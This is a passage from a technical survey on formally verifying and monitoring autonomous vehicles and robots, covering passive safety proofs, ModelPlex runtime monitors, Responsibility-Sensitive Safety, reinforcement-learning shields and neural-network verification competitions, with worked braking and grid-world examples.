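Passive safety also allows a robot to stop directly in front of a lorry that has no room to brake. Mitsch and colleagues therefore prove a stronger property, passive friendly safety, under which the robot leaves others enough space to stop. To do so, they must assume a minimum braking power and a maximum reaction time for the other vehicles. A robot that never moves is also passively safe, so they prove liveness properties of the model, which show that a safe robot can still reach its goal and cross an intersection under stated conditions.

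### Requirements that a system can meet in part

Passive safety is a weaker requirement that engineers choose once, at design time. They may also want a range of requirements, from ideal to barely acceptable, for a system that cannot always achieve the ideal. *Formal Specification and Analysis of Autonomous Systems under Partial Compliance* (Morse, Araiza-Illan and colleagues, 2016) studies a household robot that serves a person with memory loss. The robot should move slowly for safety but serve the person quickly. Six speed limits and ten time limits give 60 possible specifications. One specification is weaker than another if it permits everything the other permits and more. A limit of speed 2 and six time steps is weaker than speed 2 and five steps. It is neither weaker nor stronger than speed 4 and four steps, because each permits something the other forbids.

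The researchers used PRISM, a probabilistic model checker, to calculate how likely the robot is to succeed under each specification. In the model, the person moves at random around a grid of 49 cells. PRISM assumes the robot makes the best possible choices from its available actions, and reports the result for the least favourable starting state. With the strictest limits, speed 1 and one time step, the robot could not do the job. With more than five units of battery charge, the researchers considered three specifications acceptable: speed 4 with four steps, speed 3 with five, and speed 2 with six. They preferred the slowest for safety. The accuracy of the probabilities depends on how well the model describes the person's movements, and a real controller may choose worse actions than the calculation assumes.

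Other methods weaken requirements while the system is running. In the earlier example from Singapore, the one-metre gap beside a parked vehicle conflicted with the ban on crossing a solid line. *Runtime Resolution of Feature Interactions through Adaptive Requirement Weakening* (2023) proposes a logic called weakSTL, in which engineers state in advance how far each requirement may be relaxed. If they permitted a gap of 0.8 metres, for example, the system would reduce the gap only as far as needed to resolve the conflict. *Temporal Relaxation of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications for Resilient Control Synthesis* (2022) relaxes deadlines instead, which suits tasks such as handling an object in a fixed place. It measures lateness as a fraction of the maximum allowed. If a 60-second limit may stretch to 90 seconds, arrival at second 75 uses half the allowance.

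Weakening a requirement can hide a failure, however. *The Meaning of Requirements and Adaptation* (2012) criticises RELAX, a language that lets engineers write requirements such as "as early as possible", because runs satisfy such requirements to a degree and no run clearly violates them. A robot that arrives after an hour may well have arrived as early as possible. Setting a maximum of 90 seconds partly answers this objection, since arriving at second 91 is then a clear violation. But a robot that arrives at second 89 every day would still pass, although it never meets the original 60-second limit. Engineers can see this decline if the monitor also records whether each run meets that limit.

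### Checking predicted behaviour with SplitLTL

The monitor described so far checks only what has already happened. Many controllers predict several possible futures before they choose an action, and a monitor can check those predictions too. *Runtime Verification under Split Past and Future* (Ulus, 2026) introduces SplitLTL, a logic for doing this. (LTL, or linear temporal logic, is the logic with "always" and "eventually" described earlier.) Each SplitLTL rule has a condition on the observed past and a requirement on the predicted future.

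One such rule for a car might be "If a pedestrian has stepped onto the crossing and has not left it since, the car stays off the crossing." At each decision, one monitor updates the past condition with the latest observation. If a pedestrian is on the crossing, another monitor checks every path the controller proposes. Suppose the controller proposes continuing at the same speed, braking, and swerving across a corner of the crossing. Only braking passes, so the controller has to brake. Once the pedestrian has left, the rule allows all three.

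Ulus uses the same software for both halves of a rule. He reverses the future requirement, so that "until" becomes "since", and runs the monitor backwards from the end of each prediction. The filter does not test whether the predictions are accurate, so it accepts a path even if the controller wrongly predicts that the car will stop before the crossing. Predictions are also finite, so the car might enter the crossing just after one ends.

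There are no published timings for SplitLTL as a whole. Its monitors run on a software library called Reelay, which Ulus (*Reelay*, 2026) tested on recordings of about a million messages each, using a 3.8 GHz desktop processor. Depending on the rule, a monitor took 75 to 206 nanoseconds per message in a binary format and 182 to 480 nanoseconds in a text format. A Python version took 2 to 4 microseconds. Making the deadlines in the rules a hundred times longer had almost no effect on processing time.

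These times are short, but Ulus warns that a vehicle may generate thousands of candidate predictions, each with hundreds of states. At the binary speeds, checking 1,000 candidates of 300 states against a single rule would take roughly 20 to 60 milliseconds, a large share of the 100 milliseconds available to a controller that makes ten decisions a second. The load grows with the number of rules, but rules often share parts. In *Multi-Property Temporal Logic Monitoring*, Demir and Ulus (2026) evaluate shared parts only once and report throughput gains per property of 2 to 12 times, depending on the configuration.

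### Kinds of property compared

| Property | What engineers can prove on a model | What a monitor can check | Information the check needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never collide | Holds if the model restricts how others move | Violation only | Contact, or true distances |
| Passive safety | Holds for obstacles below a maximum speed | Violation; also the speed assumption, before any impact | Robot speed, distances, obstacle speeds |
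| Eventually arrive | Holds if nothing blocks the robot for ever | Satisfaction only | Position |
| Every request eventually receives an answer | Holds on all runs | Neither, unless there is a deadline | With a deadline: requests, answers and a clock |
| Arrive within 60 seconds | Holds, in a model with time | Satisfaction and violation | Position and an independent clock |
| Probability of success | A value or a bound | Nothing definite in one run; an estimate over many | Records of comparable runs |
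| Property of the true state | Holds, given a limit on estimation error | Only what the estimate and its error limit imply | The estimate and a valid error limit |
| Social or ethical rule | Holds, once the rule has observable conditions | Compliance with the rule, not its spirit | Triggers, exceptions and responses |
| Weakened requirement with a stated maximum | Holds, or a probability for each degree of weakening | The same verdicts as for the original kind | The same, plus the amount of weakening |
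| SplitLTL rule | Not part of the method | Which predicted paths comply | Observed history and accurate predictions |

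## How does a proof become a check that runs with the system?

A safety proof usually contains a condition that a monitor can check while the system runs. To prove that a car never hits an obstacle, for example, engineers have to work out how much room it needs to stop at each speed. A program on board can then check for that much room at every decision. This check raises an alarm while the car can still brake in time, which a check for collisions alone cannot do.

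A method called ModelPlex derives such checks from the proof automatically. It is part of KeYmaera X, the successor to the theorem prover that Mitsch and colleagues used for passive safety. Platzer (2019), in *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems*, explains that a proof is not enough without such checks, because proving a model of a bouncing ball safe and renaming the file "car" does not make any car safer. ModelPlex checks during operation whether the real system behaves like the model, which is the kind of assumption the transfer condition depends on.

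### From a model to a monitored condition

For a car approaching a stationary obstacle on a straight road, the method has four steps:

1. Engineers write a model that contains both the controller's choices and the equations of motion. At each decision, the controller either brakes at a rate *b* or accelerates at a rate *A*, and it may accelerate only if the obstacle is far enough away. The car then moves for at most *ε* seconds before the next decision.
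2. At design time, they prove that no run of the model hits the obstacle. The proof uses an invariant, a statement that is true at the start and stays true after every round of decision and motion. With *d* for the distance to the obstacle and *v* for the speed, the invariant is *d* > *v*²/2*b*, which means that the car always has more room than it needs to brake to a stop.
3. KeYmaera X derives a condition that relates the previous state (*d*, *v*) to the next one (*d*⁺, *v*⁺). The condition is true if one round of the model can lead from the first to the second. The theorem prover turns it into a formula of ordinary arithmetic and proves that the translation is correct.
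4. In operation, a program puts measurements into the formula and evaluates it. If the invariant held in the previous state and the formula is true, the invariant also holds in the next state.

Engineers can apply this method to the whole round or to the decision alone. *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* (2019) distinguishes the two resulting checks. A controller monitor checks whether the model permits a proposed decision, and can do so before the command reaches the brakes or the engine. A model monitor checks whether the measured motion matches the equations, so it can run only after the car has moved.

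The formula assumes exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Platzer, 2019) describes another tool, VeriPhy, which translates the monitors into machine code through a chain of proofs, so that rounding and compilation do not invalidate the result.

### A braking example

Suppose the car travels at 10 metres per second, brakes at 5 metres per second squared, can accelerate at 2, and makes a decision every 0.1 seconds. If it accelerates now, it cannot start to brake until the next decision. In that time it covers

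10 × 0.1 + ½ × 2 × 0.1² = 1.01 metres

and reaches 10.2 metres per second. Braking from that speed takes another

10.2² / (2 × 5) = 10.40 metres.

Accelerating is therefore safe only if the obstacle is more than about 11.4 metres away. For other values, the limit follows from the distance formula for passive safety, with the obstacle's speed *V* set to zero.

Suppose an unverified controller, perhaps a trained neural network, issues a command to accelerate when the obstacle is 11 metres away. The controller monitor rejects the command. The car brakes instead and stops after 10 metres, one metre short of the obstacle.

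The monitor accepts only what the model permits. In the model above, a moving car's controller can choose only full braking or full acceleration, so the monitor would reject keeping a constant speed even on an empty road. Mitsch and colleagues proved a second version in which the controller may choose any acceleration between these extremes, and the required distance depends on the choice. Keeping a constant speed for 0.1 seconds uses one metre, so the car needs just over 11 metres ahead of it to do so. With 11.2 metres left, a monitor derived from this version accepts constant speed and still rejects full acceleration. Engineers who want to monitor an unverified controller therefore have good reason to prove a permissive model safe.

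### When the road is wet

On a wet road, the same car might brake at only 4 metres per second squared. It is again travelling at 10 metres per second, 11 metres from the obstacle, but this time its controller brakes at once. The controller monitor accepts the decision because the model always permits braking. A tenth of a second later, the model monitor raises an alarm because the car is travelling at 9.6 metres per second instead of the 9.5 the model predicts.

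By then the car is already braking as hard as the road allows, but stopping from 10 metres per second now takes 10²/(2 × 4) = 12.5 metres. The car hits the obstacle at about 3.5 metres per second.

*Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2018) proves a theorem for each kind of alarm. If a fallback replaces a rejected decision before that decision takes effect, the invariant survives. For a mismatch between the actual motion and the physical model, the theorem shows only that a fallback would have preserved the invariant if it had intervened at the start of the step in which the mismatch occurred, and if the motion had then followed the model. The measurements reveal the mismatch only after that step is over, so the fallback may come too late.

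The car may have no way to get an earlier alarm. If it brakes gently, at 2 metres per second squared, it slows at the same rate on a wet road as on a dry one. The measurements therefore agree with the model until the car needs more grip than the wet road can provide, which is likely to be in an emergency.

One solution is to prove the system safe for the weaker brakes from the start. With *b* = 4, accelerating requires 14.0 metres instead of 11.4, and the car has to keep this larger distance on dry days too. Platzer describes a less restrictive approach that uses several models. A decision has to pass the monitors of all models that are still plausible, and the system discards a model when its predictions fail. A car with a wet-road and a dry-road model would keep the larger distance until its measurements ruled out the wet one. The system can also plan experiments to tell the models apart,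 which for this car might mean braking hard on an empty stretch of road. The safety proof requires at least one of the models to be right.

A model monitor can also raise an alarm when there is no danger. Platzer uses a model in which a bouncing ball loses no energy to prove that the ball never rises above its starting height. A real ball bounces back more slowly than the model predicts, so it violates the monitors derived from the model even though it never rises above its starting height. Allowing for some energy loss in the model would remove this false alarm.

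### Allowing for sensor error

The distance and speed in these formulas come from sensors, so the required distance has to account for their errors. Mitsch and colleagues derive and prove a condition for each of three kinds of error. The table shows these conditions applied to the car in the example.

| Source of error | Assumed limit | Distance needed to accelerate | Extra margin |
|---|---|---|---|
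| None | – | 11.4 m | – |
| Measured position | Wrong by at most 0.5 m | 11.9 m | 0.5 m |
| Measured speed | Wrong by at most 0.5 m/s | 12.5 m | 1.1 m |
| Braking | At least 80% of the commanded rate | 14.0 m | 2.6 m |

An error in position adds the same amount to the margin. An error in speed adds more because the braking distance grows with the square of the speed. The condition has to use 10.5 metres per second when the measured speed is 10. Mitsch and colleagues proved these conditions separately, so a car with all three errors would need a combined condition with its own proof.

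The model monitor also needs a tolerance, or it would report ordinary sensor noise as a mismatch. Mitsch and Platzer let it accept two consecutive readings if the model allows a transition between at least one pair of true values within the sensor's error limit of those readings. The requirement on the controller is stricter because its decision must be safe for every true value within the limit.

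This tolerance delays the alarm. Suppose the car's speed sensor on the wet road may be wrong by up to 0.5 metres per second. The model predicts that the car slows by 0.5 metres per second in each step, but it actually slows by 0.4. The difference of 0.1 is well within the tolerance, so a monitor that compares only consecutive readings accepts every step until the car hits the obstacle. Mitsch and Platzer calculate that with an error limit of Δ, the undetected deviation can reach 2Δ(*n* + 1) after *n* steps.

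The remedy is to keep a running estimate, which is the range of possible true values consistent with all the readings so far. Each new reading can narrow the range, and the monitor raises an alarm if no possible value remains. In the wet-road example, the gap between the real and predicted speeds grows by 1 metre per second every second. If the readings happen to be accurate, the monitor detects the mismatch from the running estimate after about one second, when the car has already covered 8 of its 11 metres.

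The method assumes that no sensor reading is wrong by more than the stated limit. Mitsch and Platzer leave it to other software to detect faulty sensors and correct outliers.

Generating a monitor for the obstacle-avoiding ground robot with sensor error took about half an hour on a 2.4 GHz processor and produced a formula with 10,980 operators. The robot only has to evaluate this formula, because all the proof work happens at design time. In simulations with perfect sensors, the tested monitors classified every step correctly. For a simulated water tank with random sensor error, about 94% of the steps the monitor accepted actually matched the model.

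### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

The braking example has a close relative in industry. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, or RSS, is a set of rules for self-driving cars that the company Mobileye uses as a basis for its own vehicles. A car that follows another must keep a distance that depends on both speeds. If the gap becomes too small, the rear car has to begin braking within a reaction time *ρ*, at no less than a minimum rate *b*. With *v*₁ for the speed of the rear car, *v*₂ for that of the front car and *B* for the hardest braking expected of the front car, the safe distance is:

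*v*₁*ρ* + *Aρ*²/2 + (*v*₁ + *Aρ*)²/2*b* − *v*₂²/2*B*

If the result is negative, the safe distance is zero. The first three terms give the distance the rear car travels if it accelerates for the whole reaction time and then brakes. The last term is the distance the front car covers while it stops.

With the earlier numbers and a stationary front car, the formula again gives a safe distance of 11.4 metres. If the front car is also travelling at 10 metres per second and can brake at no more than 8 metres per second squared, it covers at least 6.25 metres before it stops, and the safe distance falls to about 5.2 metres. Raising the reaction time from 0.1 seconds to one second increases that distance to about 19 metres.

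Strauss and Mitsch (2023), in *Slow Down, Move Over*, verified these rules with KeYmaera X. (Their paper prints the second term of the formula without the square of *ρ*.) They proved that cars which start at a safe distance and follow the rules never collide, both when one follows the other and when they drive towards each other in the same lane. In the second case, both cars must brake. They also proved that the distances are as short as possible, because with any smaller initial gap, some permitted behaviour leads to a collision.

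The RSS rules allow a car many accelerations, but a controller has to pick one. Strauss and Mitsch therefore wrote a controller that always accelerates as hard as it can during free driving. They proved that the rules permit all its choices, so the safety proof also covers this controller. They then translated programs of this kind into Python with a compiler they had proved correct. Every state the Python program can reach is also reachable in the model, provided rounding errors do not matter.

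In one simulated test, the rear car had a faulty controller that accelerated for one time step too long. The ModelPlex monitor raised an alarm at that moment. Braking in response would have prevented the collision, but nothing overrode the controller, and the rear car hit the front car. The monitors can also help find mistakes in an unverified model. If a simulated run ends in a collision with no earlier alarm, the model itself permits the collision.

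The proof covers only motion along the lane. Strauss and Mitsch leave sideways movement to future work, because a car can change its sideways direction without stopping first. Their model also leaves out tyre friction, so a wet road causes the same problem as before if it reduces the rear car's braking below *b*. The proof also assumes that the front car stops no faster than its brakes allow. If the front car hits a fallen tree, it stops much faster than that, and a gap of 5.2 metres may be too short.

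Because the simulated cars follow the model's own equations of motion, these tests provide little evidence about driving on real roads. Tests on hardware can reveal more. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* describes a robot arm for grasping space debris, whose developers formalised 20 requirements and monitored the arm in simulation and on a physical test rig. The monitors detected faults the developers had deliberately introduced. The experiments also showed that hardware limits affected some requirements that had seemed satisfactory in simulation. The developers based these monitors on written requirements rather than a ModelPlex proof.

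### Shields for learned decision-makers

A controller monitor does not depend on how the controller works, so engineers can also use one with a controller that learns. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward for the results, and gradually becomes more likely to choose actions that bring higher rewards. This process does not prevent it from trying dangerous actions. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) adds a filter, called a shield, that blocks such actions during and after training.

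Engineers compute the shield from a safety rule and a simplified model of the surroundings. The model can leave out anything that does not affect the rule, and it needs to list the possible outcomes of each action but not their probabilities. The computation treats the surroundings as an opponent that always chooses the worst outcome, and finds the states from which the system can stay safe forever. Researchers call these states the winning region. The shield permits an action only if every possible outcome lies in this region.

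As an example, consider a robot on a floor of eight cells. It must never fall into the pit.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | Floor | Oil | Slope | Pit |
| **B** | Floor | Floor | Floor | Charger |

At each step, the robot can stay where it is or move to a neighbouring cell, but not diagonally. On the floor and at the charger, it moves exactly as commanded. On the oil, the command may work, or the robot may slide into A3. On the slope, it always slides into the pit.

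The computation starts with all the cells except the pit, A4. It removes A3, because every action there leads to the pit. It then removes A2, because every action there might lead to A3. In each of the five remaining cells, the robot has at least one action certain to keep it among those five, so the computation stops. The winning region is A1, B1, B2, B3 and B4.

The shield therefore blocks four moves: right from A1, and up from B2, B3 and B4. It keeps the robot out of A2 even though that cell does not touch the pit. A robot that enters A2 may well get out again, but once it is on the oil, no later decision can guarantee its safety. The robot can still make all other moves and learn which of them lead to the charger.

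*Towards Responsible AI* (2025) describes shields of this kind in terms of the most permissive winning strategy, the one that rules out the fewest actions. Alshiekh and colleagues similarly prove that the shield blocks an action only if that action could lead to a violation in some environment consistent with the model and the observations so far. A coarser model allows more such environments, so its shield blocks more actions.

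The same calculation works for rules about time. Alshiekh and colleagues describe a 100-litre water tank whose valve must stay open or closed for at least three seconds after each change. Water flows in at up to 2 litres per second, possibly with none flowing out, so opening the valve can add 6 litres before it can be closed. The shield therefore prevents the controller from opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres.

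A shield can give the learner a list of safe actions to choose from, or it can let the learner choose and replace the action only if it is unsafe. The second arrangement also works for a controller that has finished learning. In either case, engineers should not assume that they can remove the shield after training, because the learner may still choose unsafe actions even if it was penalised for each correction. Platzer notes that a learner that trains with a safety monitor may come to rely on its corrections, while one that gets the monitor only after training may perform poorly because it has never practised with it.

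Alshiekh and colleagues tested shields in two grid worlds, a simulated car, the video game Seaquest and the water tank. Computing the shields took two seconds or less in the tests for which they report a time. The shielded car never hit a wall, while the unshielded car was still hitting walls at the end of training. In most of the tests, the shielded programs also learned faster.

### What a shield does not guarantee

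A shield of this kind enforces only the safety rule, so the robot in the example could move back and forth between A1 and B1 forever without reaching the charger. The guarantee also requires the robot to start in the winning region. *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (2024) points out that no strategy can ensure safety from a state outside that region, so a shield cannot guarantee the safety of a robot that starts on the oil.

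The most serious gap arises when the model is wrong. Suppose water has made B2 slippery, so a robot that tries to move right from there may drift up into A2. The shield permits the move because the model doesn't include that outcome. The calculation by Alshiekh and colleagues makes this limit explicit. If the surroundings do something that the model rules out, the system counts as having won, and the shield is not required to do anything more. Engineers can record such an event as proof that the model is wrong, but by then the robot may already be sliding towards the pit.

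Mitsch and Platzer object that shields built from discrete models ignore continuous motion and cannot detect gradual sensor drift. Engineers can answer the first objection by proving that the discrete model over-approximates the motion. The second still applies, because a shield checks decisions and does not compare measured motion with equations.

The shield also depends on knowing the true state. If the robot is in A1 but its localisation software reports B1, the shield permits a move to the right, which would be safe in B1. The robot moves onto the oil, although the model is correct and the shield has worked as designed. Some researchers build shields that account for perception errors, but the 2017 experiments did not test the effect of such errors. In Seaquest, for instance, the learner received only images of the screen, while the shield took the submarine's depth and oxygen supply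 directly from the simulator. A shield on a real vehicle has to rely on the vehicle's perception.

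## Why do conventional methods fall short for learned perception and decisions?

The methods described so far start from a requirement that engineers can write down precisely, such as a minimum distance or a forbidden cell. For a perception network, the requirement would be "report a pedestrian whenever the image contains one", but no formula defines which images contain a pedestrian. Even a 32-by-32-pixel colour image, far smaller than one from a car's camera, consists of 3,072 numbers, and there are about 10⁷³⁹⁸ such images, too many to label by hand. Engineers who want a proof therefore have to replace this requirement with a property they can write down precisely.

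### Local robustness

The usual substitute is local robustness. Engineers take one image *x*₀, choose a small distance *ε*, and require for every image *x*:

‖*x* − *x*₀‖<sub>∞</sub> ≤ *ε* → label(*x*) = label(*x*₀)

The left-hand side means that no number in the image changes by more than *ε*. If black is 0 and full brightness is 1, an *ε* of 1/255 lets each colour value move up or down by one level. For the small image above, that allows up to 3³⁰⁷², or about 10¹⁴⁶⁶, variants.

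Local robustness addresses a real weakness, since a hardly perceptible change to an image can make a well-trained network mislabel it (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026, *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*). But local robustness does not establish that the label is right. A network that labels every image "empty road" is locally robust around every image, however large the allowed change.

The result also doesn't cover images far from the chosen ones. When a pedestrian takes one step, many pixel values change by much more than 1/255. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a test set for indoor robots that uses camera movements instead of arbitrary pixel changes. These are closer to what a robot's camera records in operation, but they are tiny, for example a hundredth of a millimetre, which a car at 14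 metres per second covers in less than a millionth of a second.

Robustness over larger distances is hard to obtain. The same competition included image classifiers trained so that a verifier could prove them robust. One trained to tolerate changes of 2/255 labelled 84% of its test images correctly, and for 66% of the images, the label was correct and a verifier proved it robust. For a network of the same design trained to tolerate 8/255, these figures fell to 57% labelled correctly and 35% also proved robust.

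Another method replaces the camera with a network that generates images. For an aircraft that steers along a taxiway by camera, researchers joined an image generator to the steering network. The combined network has four inputs: the aircraft's distance from the centre line, its heading error, and two numbers that vary the surroundings. Engineers can then write requirements about positions instead of pixels. The proof covers only images that the generator can produce, so it does not apply to a wet taxiway if the generator never produces one.

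### How a verifier bounds a network's output

A neural network calculates in layers. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by weights learned in training, adds the products and applies a simple function to the sum. A common choice is ReLU, which leaves a positive sum unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero.

Consider a network with two such neurons, which decides how much a car should slow down when it strays from the centre of its lane. The input *x* is the car's offset, from −1 metre (left) to 1 metre (right), and the output *y* is the reduction in speed in metres per second:

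*a* = max(0, *x*), *b* = max(0, −*x*), *y* = *a* + *b*

The requirement is that *y* never exceeds 1.5. A verifier handles all offsets at once by passing ranges through the layers. Since *x* lies between −1 and 1, both *a* and *b* lie between 0 and 1, so *y* lies between 0 and 2. This range is correct but too wide to prove the requirement, because its upper bound combines *a* = 1, which occurs only at the right edge, with *b* = 1, which occurs only at the left edge.

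Splitting the input range solves the problem. For offsets from 0 to 1, *b* is zero, and for offsets from −1 to 0, *a* is zero. In both cases, *y* is at most 1. The two cases cover every offset, so the requirement holds.

The leading tools first use a method that needs less computation, which bounds each neuron by straight lines instead of fixed numbers. The lines preserve the fact that one neuron is low when the other is high. Over this range, *a* is never more than (1 + *x*)/2 and *b* is never more than (1 − *x*)/2. When the verifier adds the two bounds, *x* cancels and the result is *y* ≤ 1, without splitting.

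In a larger network, the lines usually give bounds wider than the true range of outputs. The tools then split the problem where the bounds are too loose, calculate new bounds for each part, and repeat. Each round of splitting can double the number of cases, so thirty rounds can produce about a billion. Most tools also search for a counterexample. If the requirement were *y* ≤ 0.8, the input *x* = 0.9 would refute it, which anyone could confirm by running the network. If a tool finds neither a proof nor a counterexample in the time allowed, the result is inconclusive.

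### What verifiers can settle in 2026

VNN-COMP is an annual competition for these tools. Each task consists of a network, a property and a time limit. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports eight teams and 16 sets of tasks in the main track, while the 2026 results list 13 tools and 24 sets. The 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 main tasks (94%), proving the property in 1,982 and finding a counterexample in 1,182. Vibecheck came second with 3,108. Its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool.

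The table shows the winner's results on six of the sets. Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, mostly weights.

| Network | Parameters | Property | Tasks | Proved | Refuted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision-avoidance advice for aircraft (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | Rules about the advice | 186 | 139 | 47 |
| Steering of a taxiing aircraft, with image generator | 203,000 | Output stays close to a simple formula | 60 | 59 | 1 |
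| Remaining life of an aircraft part | 60,000 to 262,000 | Output stays in range or changes in the right direction | 62 | 45 | 17 |
| Photo classifier (VGG16) | 138 million | Label stays the same | 18 | 18 | 0 |
| Photo classifiers (small vision transformers) | 68,000 to 76,000 | Label stays the same | 200 | 123 | 0 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9 to 1.8 million | Label stays the same | 45 | 0 | 36 |

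The difficulty of verifying a network depends on more than its size. The largest network has 138 million parameters, but some of its tasks change only a single pixel. The vision transformers are about two thousand times smaller, yet more than a third of their tasks remained unresolved. Transformers contain more complicated functions than ReLU, and the organisers of that set had removed the images that a basic method could verify.

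The traffic-sign results show that a classifier can have high test accuracy without being robust. Two of the three classifiers classified more than 95% of German test images correctly, but no tool proved any of the 45 robustness properties, and α,β-CROWN refuted 36 of them.

The overall figure of 94% applies to these tasks, not to the requirements of a working vehicle. Participants voted on which sets of tasks to include in the main track. A simple baseline tool settled 46% of the tasks, so many were easy. Other sets contain problems chosen because they are hard.

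Verifiers can also be wrong. The organisers counted one incorrect answer from α,β-CROWN, none from Vibecheck, 94 from NeuralSAT and 955 from Agate, an early version of a new tool. These counts combine false proofs with invalid or missing counterexamples, so they don't show how many proofs were false. Agate's developer attributes its poor result partly to a late bug that spoiled its counterexamples.

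The count can also miss false proofs. When tools disagree, the organisers accept a claimed violation only if it comes with a valid counterexample, so a false proof stands if nobody finds one. The tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 vision-transformer tasks, against 123 for the winner. The organisers of that set had already removed nearly all images with known counterexamples, and they warn that the set may not expose unsound tools. One remedy is to plant counterexamples that are hard to find, as in another of the competition's sets. A stronger remedy, which Ladner and colleagues name as a long-term goal, is to require every tool to output a proof that a separate program can check.

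Rounding also adds doubt to verification results. Many verifiers analyze the network as if its arithmetic were exact, but the deployed network runs on a computer that rounds. When an output lies very close to the limit, the same input can count as a violation on one machine and not on another.

### Why proof came early for ACAS Xu

The collision-avoidance networks in the table are the field's best-known success. ACAS Xu advises an aircraft when and how to turn to avoid another. Its benchmark has 45 networks, each with 300 neurons, that give one of five pieces of advice. In 2017, researchers checked them against ten properties. Some checks took seconds, others took days, and a few never finished. In 2026, three tools settled all 186 combinations of network and property, with a limit of about two minutes for each.

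This was possible partly because each network has only five inputs, so a verifier can split their ranges into small pieces without creating an unmanageable number of cases. The inputs are also physical quantities, such as the distance to the other aircraft and the speeds of both, so engineers can directly write a rule about, for example, the advice for an intruder that is far away and much slower. A camera image has thousands or millions of inputs, and no single one indicates anything about a pedestrian.

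A proof of this kind still covers only one output at a time. It shows what the network advises in a given situation, but not whether the aircraft stays safe after following a series of these advisories.

### Following a learned controller through time

In a closed loop, each decision changes the next input, so errors that are harmless individually can add up. Sasaki and colleagues report on a competition in checking whole loops. In one of its problems, a system related to ACAS Xu uses networks to advise a pilot to climb or descend. An aircraft is descending towards another about 130 feet (40 metres) below. The networks give new advice every second, and the aircraft must stay more than 100 feet apart vertically for ten seconds.

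With an initial descent of 19.5 feet per second, the tool CORA proved that the requirement held even if the pilot always chose the least favourable acceleration the advice permitted. At 22.5 feet per second, the requirement held if the pilot always chose the middle of the permitted range, but failed for the least favourable choice. At 25.5 feet per second, it failed in both cases. The networks were the same throughout, so checking their individual outputs could not have revealed these differences.

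CORA uses reachability analysis, which calculates an over-approximation of the states the system could be in after each step, meaning a set that includes all of them and possibly others. If none of these sets contains an unsafe state, the system is safe over the period analyzed.

Suppose a robot drives along a corridor with walls 1.2 metres either side of the centre line. Every second, a neural network moves the robot sideways to correct its offset *x* from that line. A verifier has shown that the correction is always within 0.1 metres of half the offset, so the next offset is always within 0.1 metres of 0.5*x*. If the robot starts anywhere between 0 and 1 metre from the centre line, the range of possible offsets shrinks, as the middle column of the table shows.

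| Time | Correction linked to offset | Correction treated as independent |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 to 1 m | 0 to 1 m |
| 1 s | −0.1 to 0.6 m | −0.6 to 1.1 m |
| 2 s | −0.15 to 0.4 m | −1.25 to 1.5 m |
| 3 s | −0.18 to 0.3 m | −2.1 to 2.23 m |

The right-hand column comes from a cruder analysis that calculates the range of offsets and the range of corrections separately and subtracts one from the other. It therefore allows for a robot on the centre line that receives the correction meant for a robot one metre away. After two seconds, the calculated set includes both walls, although the real robot is settling near the centre line. The analysis loses the same information as in the two-neuron network, but here each step starts from the inflated result of the previous one.

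Bounds also widen because of the shapes tools use to describe sets. If a tool stores only boxes with sides parallel to the axes and the true set is a square turned by 45 degrees, the smallest such box has twice the area. If the set keeps turning and the tool draws a new box each time, the area can double repeatedly. More flexible shapes reduce this error but take more computing time. Curved motion adds another error, because tools usually approximate it with simpler functions.

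*Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) addresses the first problem by carrying straight-line bounds through several time steps, which preserves the link between offset and correction. Its tool, CLIPPER, can also split the set of states partway through a run instead of only at the start. With the same number of splits, splitting partway through made the final set 1.4 to 1.7 times smaller on two test problems. CLIPPER proved six of the eight requirements in its test suite that appear to hold. Neither CLIPPER nor the five other tools in the comparison could prove the remaining two, which were for a quadrotor drone and a docking spacecraft.

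In the 2026 closed-loop competition, CORA proved 14 of 23 requirements, refuted seven and left two open. It proved one of the 14, for a cart that balances a pole, only after each side of the four-dimensional starting region was cut to 40% of its length, which left less than 3% of the original region. For the docking spacecraft, simulated runs looked stable, but they don't prove that it is safe. The calculated set "explodes over time", which is not evidence that the spacecraft is unsafe.

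CORA did prove the quadrotor requirement in this competition, in 33 seconds. The competition's model has the drone moving continuously, whereas Akinwande and colleagues used a version that updates the drone's state every tenth of a second, so results for one do not automatically carry over to the other.

Training can make a controller easier to verify. CORA took 412 seconds to prove that a conventionally trained network would get a robot to its goal without hitting an obstacle, but about two seconds for a network trained to tolerate uncertainty about the robot's state.

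Engineers can also avoid following the set through time by looking for a set of safe states that the system never leaves, as in the ModelPlex proofs. In one VNN-COMP benchmark, a second neural network defines this set, and the verifier only has to check one step from each state in it. Three tools settled all 12 of these tasks, proving six and refuting six. The systems in these tasks have two to six state variables.

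Most of these problems are small. The controllers in the closed-loop competition have at most a few hundred neurons per layer and receive exact positions and speeds instead of camera images, and the longest run lasts 40 seconds. Researchers have gone further with an underwater vehicle that follows pipes and cables. According to *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems*, they verified both the networks that interpret its sonar images and aspects of the whole loop, and used simulation to check the models.

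### Three million hours without an accident

Testing needs no formula for "pedestrian", because people can recognise an accident when it happens, but the number of hours needed makes it difficult. Leahy and colleagues give the example of a safety target of fewer than one accident per million hours of daylight driving on major highways.

If accidents occur independently at a constant rate of *λ* per hour, the probability of driving *T* hours without one is e<sup>−*λT*</sup>. At a rate of one per million hours, this probability falls to 5% when *λT* = ln 20 ≈ 3.0, or after about three million hours. If a car drives that long without an accident, engineers can say with 95% confidence that its accident rate is below one per million hours.

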